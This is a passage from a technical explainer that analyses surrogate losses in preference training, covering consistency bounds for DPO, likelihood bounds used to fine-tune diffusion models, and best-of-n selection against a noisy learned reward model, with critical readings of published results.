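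Calibration also gives a numerical bound on ranking error. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible value, and its excess ranking error is defined the same way. For the hinge loss, the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss. For the logistic loss, it is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss in nats, so an excess of 0.02 nats allows up to 20 percentage points of extra ranking error. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) uses a bound of this form. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the bound is tighter when few pairs divide people almost evenly. In the best case, the excess ranking error is at most proportional to the excess loss.

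The guarantee is weak because the "lowest possible value" is taken over all functions, including ones that no network in use can represent. In the one-parameter example, everyone agrees on every pair, so that value is zero. The run ends with an excess of 0.175 nats, which allows an error rate of up to 59%. Further training can't reduce the excess, because $s = 1$ is already the best the model can do. Calibration guarantees that minimising the surrogate over all functions also minimises the ranking error, but this model can't get close to that minimum.

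### H-consistency and minimisability gaps

H-consistency bounds compare a model with the best in its own class $\mathcal{H}$, such as the networks of a given architecture. Let $L(h)$ be the ranking error of model $h$ and $U(h)$ its surrogate loss, and let $L^*_{\mathcal H}$ and $U^*_{\mathcal H}$ be the lowest values in the class. The bound has the form

$$L(h) - L^*_{\mathcal H} + M_L \;\le\; \Gamma\big(U(h) - U^*_{\mathcal H} + M_U\big),$$

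where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing concave function with $\Gamma(0) = 0$. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) contrasts this with the older property of Bayes-consistency, which is only a statement about the limit and gives no guarantee for a model that falls short of the minimum.

The terms $M_L$ and $M_U$ are minimisability gaps, which are unrelated to the gap $U - L$ between a bound and the true loss. A minimisability gap is the lowest average loss that a single model in the class can reach, minus the average loss from choosing the best model separately for each pair. It measures how much improving the fit on some pairs worsens it on others.

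In the one-parameter example, $M_L$ is zero because one setting, $s = 0$, ranks every pair correctly. The best single setting for the logistic loss is $s = 1$, which gives 0.175 nats. Nine pairs do best at $s = 1$ and the tenth at $s = 0$, so choosing the setting separately for each pair would lower the loss to 0.108 nats, and $M_U$ is the difference, 0.067 nats. At the end of training the surrogate excess within the class is zero, but the bound is still $\Gamma(0.067)$, which must be at least the 10% error rate. Minimising the surrogate perfectly therefore ensures the best ranking in the class only if the surrogate's minimisability gap is zero.

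The gaps vanish when the class contains every function. Mohri and Zhong (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that the gap for the logistic loss also vanishes if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class contains the true reward function. Neither condition is easy to check for a language model.

### A negative result for DPO-style losses

Mohri and Zhong prove that no useful $\Gamma$ exists for some classes. They assume that the class can rank any given pair either way and that it contains a model giving every response the same score. They also assume that for any positive number, however small, there is some pair whose scores no model in the class can separate by more than that number. They call this last condition equicontinuity and expect it to hold for near-synonymous responses. Under these assumptions, any $\Gamma$ that works for every data distribution must be at least 1 everywhere.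 Since an error rate can't exceed 1, such a bound rules out nothing.

The proof uses a single pair in which everyone prefers the second response, but no model can produce a margin above 0.01. The best model ranks the pair correctly with a loss of 0.688 nats. A model that gives both responses equal scores has a loss of 0.693 nats, and its tie counts as an error. A model can therefore have a 100% error rate when its surrogate loss is only 0.005 nats above that of a model with no errors, and lowering the margin limit makes this excess arbitrarily small. *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) had already proved a similar result for linear models and neural networks, and used it to argue for letting a model decline to rank some pairs.

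A DPO loss of zero means no ranking errors, because the upper bound above limits the error rate to the loss divided by 0.693. Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but the bound rules this out and their theorem doesn't show it. The excess loss over the best model in the class can approach zero without improving the ranking, but the loss itself never falls below 0.688 in the proof.

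How far the theorem applies to language models is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohri and Zhong assume that a language model's scores can be multiplied by any factor. If a class of models allows this and can rank every pair either way, it can also make the score difference for every pair arbitrarily large, which contradicts the theorem's assumption of equicontinuity. They use the same scaling assumption for a positive result. If there are finitely many pairs, preferences on each pair are unanimous, and some model ranks them all correctly, then driving the DPO loss to zero gives a perfect ranking. The negative result fits better where something limits the size of score differences, as fine-tuning a small set of added weights may do.

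### Margins that depend on the pair

As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong propose requiring every model in the class to give every pair a margin of at least $c$ in absolute value. The excess ranking error is then at most the excess DPO loss divided by $c$, apart from the minimisability gaps. Continuous networks generally can't meet this condition. If a network ranks one response higher for some prompts and the other higher for different prompts, its margin must pass through zero somewhere in between.

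They therefore put the requirement into the loss, replacing $m$ with $m - \gamma$ for a target margin $\gamma$. With the minimisability gaps left out, the resulting bound is

$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess shifted loss}}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})} + A_\gamma.$$

The extra term $A_\gamma$ measures how far the class falls short of the target margin. Mohri and Zhong describe a margin as necessary and sufficient for consistency, but this bound doesn't establish either. Its proof also works with $\gamma = 0$. In the single-pair example, where margins can't exceed 0.01, a target margin of 1 gives $A_\gamma = 0.994$. The new bound then allows nearly 100% error too, so the counterexample still applies to the shifted loss.

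A fixed target also requires a model to separate responses that mean the same thing. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) scales the target by the distance $\Delta$ between the two responses, for example between numerical representations of their meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta - \tau\,\Delta(y_w, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall scale. The theorem for this idea covers a weighted version, in which each pair's loss is divided by its value at a margin of zero. SA-DPO as defined has no such weights.

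Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant with a fixed target margin and no reference policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback preference data and Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller set from Argilla, with five runs of each method. They called a test pair distinct if its responses differed in meaning by more than the median, and ambiguous if they differed by less.

| Test pairs ranked correctly | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
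|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small outside the hardest pairs. We can't attribute all of them to adapting the margin, because SimPO also drops the reference policy, which SA-DPO keeps. On 200 open-ended prompts, a learned judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time. Sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way, and the judge is only a surrogate for human preference.

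A test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms is harder to interpret. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to SA-DPO relaxing the margin on such pairs. But plain DPO has no target margin to relax, and adding one can only raise the loss of a given policy. SA-DPO also finished with a larger margin on these pairs than DPO did, about 6.3 against 1.7, which is the opposite of what their explanation would imply.

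### From surrogate excess to policy error

Developers care about ranking errors because they affect the resulting policy, and the guarantee weakens with each step away from the surrogate. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, extends the analysis all the way to the policy. The target is the policy with the highest expected reward within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. The paper assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response to another is an unknown increasing function of the difference in reward, not necessarily the Bradley-Terry function.

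The ranking error in this chain involves two preference records, one in which the first-listed response won and one in which it lost. An error occurs if the policy's score difference, first response minus second, is larger in the record where the first response lost. The chain has three steps.

1. A logistic excess of $\varepsilon$ allows an excess ranking error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Agarwal derives this from the fact that the excess is at least twice the squared error in the predicted probabilities. If the two kinds of record are equally common, the limit is $2.83\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
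2. An excess ranking error of $\delta$ allows an error of order $\sqrt{\delta}$ in the score differences, once one has rescaled them as well as possible. The ranking error is also flat near its optimum, so a second square root appears.
3. The error in the policy's probabilities is at most proportional to the error in the scores.

Together these bounds limit the policy error to order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a surrogate excess of 0.0001 allows a ranking excess of 0.01 and a policy error of 0.1. Halving the limit on policy error requires a surrogate excess 16 times smaller. Kallus calls this a conservative worst case, and the bound on ranking excess is tighter when few comparisons are nearly even. Maximising the ranking measure directly would avoid the need for that bound, but the measure is also a step function, so gradient methods can't optimise it.

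The result needs several assumptions:

- The policy class contains the target policy, and the divergence limit prevents the policy from simply choosing the highest-reward response.
- Scores are bounded, and the data cover the pairs of responses that the reference policy would produce.
- If any function of a policy's score differences nearly reproduces the true ones, a straight-line function does about as well.
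- The curve linking reward to choice is neither flat nor vertical over the relevant range, and the true differences are spread over an interval without clumps or holes.
- Every response that the reference policy can produce has at least some fixed minimum probability.

The last assumption is a problem for language models, because any particular response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, which may make the constant in the third step correspondingly large. The difficulty with restricted classes also applies to the first step, because it measures the logistic excess against all functions.

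The chain also doesn't apply directly to DPO, which compares the two responses within each record. Kallus derives a variant of DPO that compares records with each other, because correct order within pairs generally doesn't determine the policy. For example, rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 rank three responses in the same order as rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, but with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.5$, the first set gives the middle response a probability of 42% and the second gives it 13%. The logistic loss uses the strength of preferences as well as their direction, but it recovers the right reward differences only if the Bradley-Terry curve is correct. In Kallus's simulations, DPO did well when the curve was correct and got worse as the true curve moved away from Bradley-Terry.

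Calibration does not constrain the scores of responses absent from the data. If the data compare only responses A and B, a model can rank them perfectly and still give any score to a third response C, even if the trained policy goes on to produce C.

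## Likelihood bounds in the training of diffusion models

DPO and reinforcement learning both need the probability that a policy assigns to a response. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so this probability is a product of one term per token, and a single pass through the network computes them all. Diffusion models generate differently, and their probabilities can't be computed in practice, so developers use a lower bound instead. Raising the bound raises the minimum possible value of the probability, but fine-tuning also lowers the bound for bad outputs, which doesn't guarantee that their probability falls.

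### How diffusion models generate

An image diffusion model is trained with a fixed noising process, which turns a clean image $y$ into increasingly noisy versions $y_1, \dots, y_T$ until nothing of the image remains. The network takes a noisy version and predicts the noise in it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure random noise and removes a little at each step. Diffusion language models mask tokens instead of adding noise. The noising process masks more and more tokens, and the network predicts the masked ones. Generation starts from a fully masked text and fills in a few tokens at a time, in any order.

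Many different paths can lead to the same output. If $z$ stands for a path, meaning the whole series of intermediate versions, then the probability of the output is a sum over paths (an integral, for images):

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(y, z).$$

A text of 256 tokens, filled in one at a time, has 256! possible orders, a number with 507 digits.

### Lower and upper bounds on the log-likelihood

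The evidence lower bound (ELBO) replaces this sum with an average over paths drawn from the noising process $q$, which is easy to sample:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid y)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y,z)}{q(z \mid y)}\right] = \log \pi_\theta(y) - D^-(y).$$

The discrepancy $D^-(y)$ is the KL divergence between the noising process's paths and the paths by which the model would have reached $y$. It is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. In the terms used in earlier sections, $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the true loss, $-\mathrm{ELBO}(y)$ is the upper bound and $D^-(y)$ is the gap.

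Pretraining maximises the ELBO on real data. For text, this means predicting masked tokens. For images, it means minimising the squared error of the predicted noise, up to the weighting of each noise level. Raising the ELBO is the safe direction because it raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

The evidence upper bound (EUBO) is a ceiling:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(y) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid y)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y,z)}{q(z \mid y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right] = \log \pi_\theta(y) + D^+(y), \qquad \alpha \ge 1.$$

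The EUBO's discrepancy $D^+$ is also never negative, and both discrepancies are zero when the two sets of paths match. The EUBO is much harder to compute than the ELBO because it takes the logarithm of an average over entire paths, while the ELBO splits into separate terms for each step. At $\alpha = 1$ the EUBO equals the log-likelihood, so computing it is as hard as computing the log-likelihood itself.

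### From DPO to Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to image generators as Diffusion-DPO. Only some steps in the method's derivation are inequalities. Two later papers retrace the derivation: *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026).

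1. The KL-regularised objective charges the policy for its divergence from the reference policy on finished images, which nobody can compute. Diffusion-DPO charges for the divergence between whole paths instead. This is a true inequality, since the divergence between paths is at least as large, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old one.
2. The DPO derivation then goes through with paths in place of responses. The margin becomes an average over the paths by which the model might have produced each image:
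$$m = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(z \mid y)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w, z_w)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w, z_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l, z_l)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l, z_l)}\right].$$
This is a change of objective. Each averaged log-ratio equals the log-ratio for the finished image plus a KL divergence between the two models' paths, and these extra terms need not cancel.
3. Each log-ratio is a sum over $T$ steps, or $T$ times the average over a random step $t$. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality allows this average to move outside it. The result is a true upper bound on the loss from step 2.
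4. Sampling the paths by which the model would have reached a given image is also intractable, so the noising process supplies them. This is an approximation, and it can push the loss either way. (Li and colleagues write out this substitution for their own variant of the loss.)
5. Each log-ratio now reduces to a difference in squared error. Let $e_\theta(y)$ be the policy's error in predicting the noise added to $y$, and $e_{\rm ref}(y)$ the reference policy's. Then
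$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T \omega_t\big[(e_\theta(y_w) - e_{\rm ref}(y_w)) - (e_\theta(y_l) - e_{\rm ref}(y_l))\big]\Big)\Big],$$
where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level.

Li and colleagues describe the per-step loss as an upper bound on the alignment objective, but the bound is no longer guaranteed from step 4. Developers minimise an estimate of a bound on a modified objective.

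Like the ordinary DPO loss, the final loss constrains only a difference, so it can fall while the errors on both images rise. Jiang, Wen and Liu also tested Diffusion-DPO on two-dimensional points drawn from eight clusters, four of them labelled good. The model did not match the ideal distribution, and with long training it overfitted and collapsed onto a few clusters.

### A wider margin with worse denoising

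In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the denoising error on preferred and rejected images while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on human preferences between pairs of images. The margin between the two errors widened as intended, but only because both errors rose and the error on the rejected images rose faster. (Similarly, preferred responses lose probability when ordinary language models are trained with DPO.) With longer training, two automatic scores of image quality rose and then levelled off or fell, and the samples developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

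A higher denoising error means a lower ELBO, but the preferred images may not have become less likely, because the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood may have grown instead. The decline in scores and sample quality is better evidence of harm, although the scores come from learned models of human preference and so are surrogates too.

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the push away from the rejected image whenever it would damage the preferred one. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the preferred error and raises the rejected one, with weight $\lambda$ on the latter, changes the preferred error by approximately

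$$-\eta\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\right).$$

If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, the preferred error doesn't rise for any $\lambda$. Otherwise, it doesn't rise as long as $\lambda \le \|g_w\|^2 / (g_w \cdot g_l)$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 2$, the limit is $\lambda = 0.5$. Plain Diffusion-DPO has $\lambda = 1$, so the preferred error rises by $\eta$.

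Fu and colleagues normally run a further approximation. Comparing gradients with respect to all the network's parameters takes a lot of computation, so they use gradients with respect to its output. They also multiply the limit by a safety factor $1-\mu$, with $\mu$ chosen by experiment between 0.2 and 0.9, and never let $\lambda$ exceed 1. The guarantee therefore holds exactly only for the version with full parameter gradients, and only for small steps, since strong curvature can break it. The approximation seems to make little difference to performance in practice. The full-gradient version scored almost the same and took 314 seconds per training step, compared with 184 for the approximation.

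| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2088 | 0.2697 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 |
| Diffusion-DPO, fixed $\lambda$ | 0.2158 | 0.2803 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.2827 |
| Ordinary training on preferred images only | 0.2168 | 0.2838 |

Both columns are learned preference scores. A fixed $\lambda$ already achieves about two thirds of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO, so most of the benefit seems to come from pushing less hard on rejected images rather than from adjusting the push at each step. Ordinary training on the preferred images, with no rejected images, does about as well. The case for Diffusion-SDPO is stronger on the larger SDXL model, where it reached 0.2308 on PickScore, compared with 0.2290 for the untuned model and 0.2228 for ordinary training on the preferred images.

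### Lowering the bound of a bad sample

*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem for text with a model that generates two tokens, each A or B. The model starts with both positions blank and picks at random which to fill first. The probability of the output AA is therefore the arithmetic mean of its probabilities under the two orders. The ELBO averages the logarithms of these two probabilities, so $e^{\mathrm{ELBO}}$ is their geometric mean.

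| AA, first position first | AA, second position first | True probability | $e^{\mathrm{ELBO}}$ | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 1.52 |

Suppose AA is a bad answer and training tries to make it rarer by lowering its ELBO. Going down the table, the ELBO falls steadily, but AA becomes more common. The two orders assign AA increasingly different probabilities, so the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood grows by more than the ELBO falls. Because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, lowering it does not guarantee that AA becomes rarer.

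Lowering the ELBO of AA on its own would not produce this result, because reducing any of the four probabilities reduces both columns. Something else has to raise two of them. Updates for other samples can easily do so in a real network, because all outputs share the same parameters.

The same problem affects DPO for diffusion language models, where developers commonly substitute the ELBO for each log-probability. The margin that training sees is then

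$$\hat{m} = m - \beta\big(\Delta D^-_w - \Delta D^-_l\big),$$

where $m$ is the true DPO margin and $\Delta D^-$ is the amount by which each response's gap exceeds its gap under the reference policy. Training can widen $\hat{m}$ by loosening the bound on the rejected response, without making that response any less likely. This substitution is in use at scale. The developers of LLaDA2.0, a family of diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters, trained with it on 1.5 million preference pairs and estimated each ELBO from a single random masking.

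In reinforcement learning, bad samples are those with a negative advantage, meaning a reward below the average for the prompt. The usual update follows the policy gradient, the average of $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over sampled responses, where $A$ is the advantage. McAllister and colleagues' flow policy optimisation (FPO) replaces the log-likelihood with the ELBO. This is reasonable for good samples, whose ELBO training raises. For bad samples, training lowers the ELBO, which is only a lower bound, so the log-likelihood itself need not fall.

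Wang and colleagues tested a way to avoid the problem by adding a constant to all rewards until none is negative, so that training only ever raises the ELBO. With exact likelihoods, the constant wouldn't change the average gradient. This kept the bound valid, but training was still ineffective. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the two versions they tested averaged 25.4% and 31.6%, while their own method reached 69.9%.

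### An upper bound for bad samples

Their method, sandwiched policy gradient (SPG), raises the ELBO of good samples and lowers the EUBO of bad ones. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}_{A \ge 0}\, A\,\mathrm{ELBO}(y) + \mathbb{1}_{A<0}\, A\,\mathrm{EUBO}(y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[A \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The inequality holds because multiplying an upper bound by a negative advantage gives a lower bound. The right-hand side has the same gradient as the expected reward at the policy that produced the samples, but it is not the expected reward, and its value means little. A bound on that value is therefore weaker protection than it appears to be.

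The upper bound also needs an approximation. Wang and colleagues derive one that can be estimated token by token but includes an added constant. For $n$ tokens and $T$ evenly spaced noise levels, their formula gives a constant of $n^2\log(T-1)/\alpha$ when $\alpha < n$. With 256 tokens, 129 levels and $\alpha = 1.5$, that is about 212,000 nats, and it grows without limit as the levels get finer. They drop the constant because it doesn't depend on the parameters and so doesn't affect the gradient. Without it, the approximation is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. In the last row of the table above, it gives AA a probability of 0.34 with $\alpha = 1.5$, which is below the true value of 0.41.

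Training on it can still move the model in a better direction than training on the ELBO does. The next table uses the same row and shows how sensitive each quantity is to the two probabilities of putting A in the first position.

| Gradient with respect to | The larger probability (0.9) | The smaller probability (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihood | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| SPG's approximate upper bound | 1.07 | 0.36 |
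| ELBO | 0.56 | 5.00 |

Almost all of AA's probability comes from the order in which both tokens are likely, so making AA rarer means reducing the 0.9. But the ELBO's gradient is nine times stronger on the 0.1 than on the 0.9, and the 0.1 has little probability left to remove. This is a better argument for SPG than the inequality, because training follows the gradient.

Wang and colleagues tested SPG on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. With responses of 256 tokens, it beat the best earlier method by 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 2.6 on MATH500 (harder mathematics), 18.4 on Countdown and 27.0 on Sudoku with three worked examples in the prompt. To see how much of this came from the upper bound, they varied only the treatment of bad samples and averaged the results over three response lengths.

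| Treatment of bad samples | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Approximate upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from penalising bad samples at all. Replacing the ELBO with the upper bound adds 2.2 points on Countdown and 3.7 on Sudoku but loses 0.7 on MATH500. A mixture of the two performs best, although it is not an upper bound even in theory. Wang and colleagues explain that the upper bound is hard to estimate from a few random maskings, and that mixing in the ELBO stabilises the gradient.

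On Countdown, the choice of masking in training mattered more. LLaDA generates text one 32-token block at a time, and within each block it first fills the blanks it is most confident about. The standard ELBO assumes a random order over the whole text, so strictly it bounds the likelihood under a different procedure from the one LLaDA uses. Wang and colleagues changed the masking in training to imitate the blocks. With the upper bound alone, this change raised the Countdown score from 45.4% to 69.3%.

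These scores provide little evidence of whether over-optimisation occurs late in training. Wang and colleagues evaluated each run every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, so a later decline would not appear in the main results.

### Drift of the bound and drift of the gradient

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, explain the instability of these methods as a drift in two stages. First the ELBO drifts away from the log-likelihood as training loosens the bound. Then the gradient drifts too, because

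$$\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}(y) = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) - \nabla D^-(y).$$

When the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is zero, it is at its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the ELBO's gradient equals that of the log-likelihood. A well-pretrained model starts close to this condition, which would explain why FPO works at first. As the gap grows, part of each update changes the gap instead of the likelihood. The error in FPO's policy gradient is at most $A_{\max}\sqrt{2K\bar{D}}$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, $K$ bounds the curvature of the gap and $\bar{D}$ is the average gap on the policy's own samples, so quadrupling the average gap doubles the bound.

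They make the same objection to SPG. Its objective is a lower bound that becomes exact at the optimum, but this doesn't make the gradient correct before training gets there. The gradient table above supports this objection. SPG's gradient has a much better direction than the ELBO's, but it is still three times too strong on the smaller probability.

The proposed remedy, DiPOD, keeps the bound tight throughout training. In its ideal form, it alternates between two stages. The first freezes a copy of the current policy, samples from it and maximises the ELBO on those samples. The best possible result is a model with the same output distribution and no gap, so this stage tightens the bound without changing the policy. The second stage takes ordinary policy-gradient steps. If the first stage always gets within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum and leaves the policy unchanged, a small enough policy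 step improves the true return unless the return's gradient is already of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof assumes that the network can represent each policy with no gap, which for text would require every order of filling in the tokens to give the same probabilities.

Running the first stage to completion before every update would be slow. The practical version adds one term to each update, where $G(y)$ is the FPO or SPG gradient for a sample:

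$$G(y) + c\,\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}(y).$$

The extra term raises the ELBO of every sample, including bad answers. Averaged over samples from the current policy, however, its only effect is to shrink the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over these samples is zero because probabilities sum to one, so the extra term averages to $-c$ times the average gradient of the gap.

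With FPO, the new term is the same as adding $c$ to every advantage, apart from FPO's limits on step size. DiPOD is therefore a mild form of the reward shifting that failed for Wang and colleagues. They shifted by enough to make every advantage non-negative, whereas DiPOD's language experiments mostly use $c = 0.05$. A large shift raises the ELBO of bad answers almost as much as that of good ones, and with a finite number of samples the unwanted parts of the updates don't cancel.

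### Tests of DiPOD

Jiang and colleagues first measured the gap in the same two-token setting. Six numbers describe the whole model, so they could calculate the log-likelihood, the ELBO and the gap exactly at each of 1,500 training steps. The rewards were 0.8 for AA, 1 for AB, 0.7 for BA and 1 for BB. The gap started at zero and grew substantially under both FPO and SPG, though more under FPO. Adding the ELBO term to either method limited the gap. They also computed the gradients without sampling, so noise can't explain the result. This is direct evidence for the first stage of the drift. The plot doesn't show the expected reward, so it doesn't establish that the drift made the policy worse.

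Nobody can measure the gap in a full-sized model, so the evidence there is indirect. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the same four tasks, this time with no worked examples for Sudoku. The accuracies are percentages for responses of 256 tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| FPO | 81.50 | 36.60 | 12.50 | 6.88 |
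| FPO with DiPOD | 83.24 | 37.00 | 75.39 | 25.78 |
| SPG | 84.23 | 37.80 | 51.95 | 25.12 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.91 | 40.00 | 80.08 | 97.56 |

FPO left the model worse at Countdown than before training, as one would expect if its gradient had stopped tracking the reward. DiPOD raised the Countdown score from 12.50 to 75.39, and raised SPG's Sudoku accuracy from 25.12 to 97.56. The mathematics scores barely changed, with GSM8K rising by 1.74 points over FPO and 0.68 over SPG. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the fixed response length limits progress on mathematics.

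They caution that results can vary substantially between random seeds, and they used the seed from SPG's published code throughout. Several details suggest this caution is warranted.

- Sudoku runs tend to settle at about 25%, 40% or nearly 100%. A jump from 25% to 97% may therefore reflect which of these levels one run happened to reach.
- The gains over SPG on the two puzzles are specific to responses of 256 tokens. At 128 tokens, SPG scored 68.80 on Countdown without DiPOD and 44.53 with it, and at 512 tokens the figures were 70.30 and 55.47. SPG alone was also ahead on Sudoku at both lengths.
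- The best coefficient lies in a narrow range. Countdown accuracy was 55.47 at $c = 0.03$, 80.08 at 0.05 and 52.73 at 0.07, with the same seed each time.
- The SPG baseline is low. For Countdown at 256 tokens, also without worked examples, Wang and colleagues reported 70.7, not 51.95. Measured against their figures, DiPOD gains 9 points on Countdown and nothing on MATH500, and it is slightly behind on GSM8K.

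DiPOD's improvement over FPO on Countdown is too large for the last of these points to matter, but it also comes from a single seed. Runs with more seeds would show whether DiPOD makes good outcomes more common or only changed the outcome for this seed.

Some support comes from robotics. Jiang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to make a simulated humanoid robot follow recorded movements, and ran the bound-tightening stage once, before any reward training. Rewards then rose faster on all six movements than with the unmodified method, an improved version of FPO. The extra stage took about a minute and a half of a roughly four-hour run. The experiment shows that starting with a tight bound helps, but it doesn't test whether keeping the bound tight matters later in training.

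Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025) abandon the ELBO in *d-TreeRPO*, arguing that it is biased and takes many passes through the network to estimate well. They instead estimate each new token's probability from a single pass, and prove that the error shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If both the estimate and the probability along the actual filling order are at least 0.9, their logarithms differ by at most 0.105 nats. They therefore add a term that makes the model more confident, but keep it weak early in training because a confident model explores fewer alternatives. Like DiPOD, their method changes the model so that the surrogate becomes more accurate. On the same base model, it gained 86.2 points on Sudoku and 51.6 on Countdown, but part of that gain comes from a finer-grained reward, which scores partly finished answers by how well their continuations turn out.

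## Optimising against a learned reward model

The likelihood bounds used for diffusion models are upper bounds on the true loss, unless an approximation invalidates them. A reward model only estimates the true reward and does not bound it, so the response with the highest score may be worthless.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It involves no training, and a larger $n$ means more optimisation.

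Because this procedure uses only the ranking of the responses, one can calculate how far it moves from the reference policy. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

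The best of 100 is therefore 3.6 nats from the reference policy and the best of 60,000 is 10.0.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The formula is nearly exact when the same response rarely comes up twice, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, that is 0.002 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact if scores vary continuously and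 no two responses have the same score.

### Selection on error

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian with the same variance. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the largest of 100 Gaussian draws averages 2.51. The proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best of 100 has a proxy reward 3.55 above the mean. Its true reward is only 1.77 above the mean, because half of any high score is luck. If both rewards are measured from their means,

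$$\mathbb{E}[\text{truth} \mid \text{proxy} = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \frac{c}{2}.$$

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

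The true reward lags further behind the proxy as $n$ grows, but it never falls.

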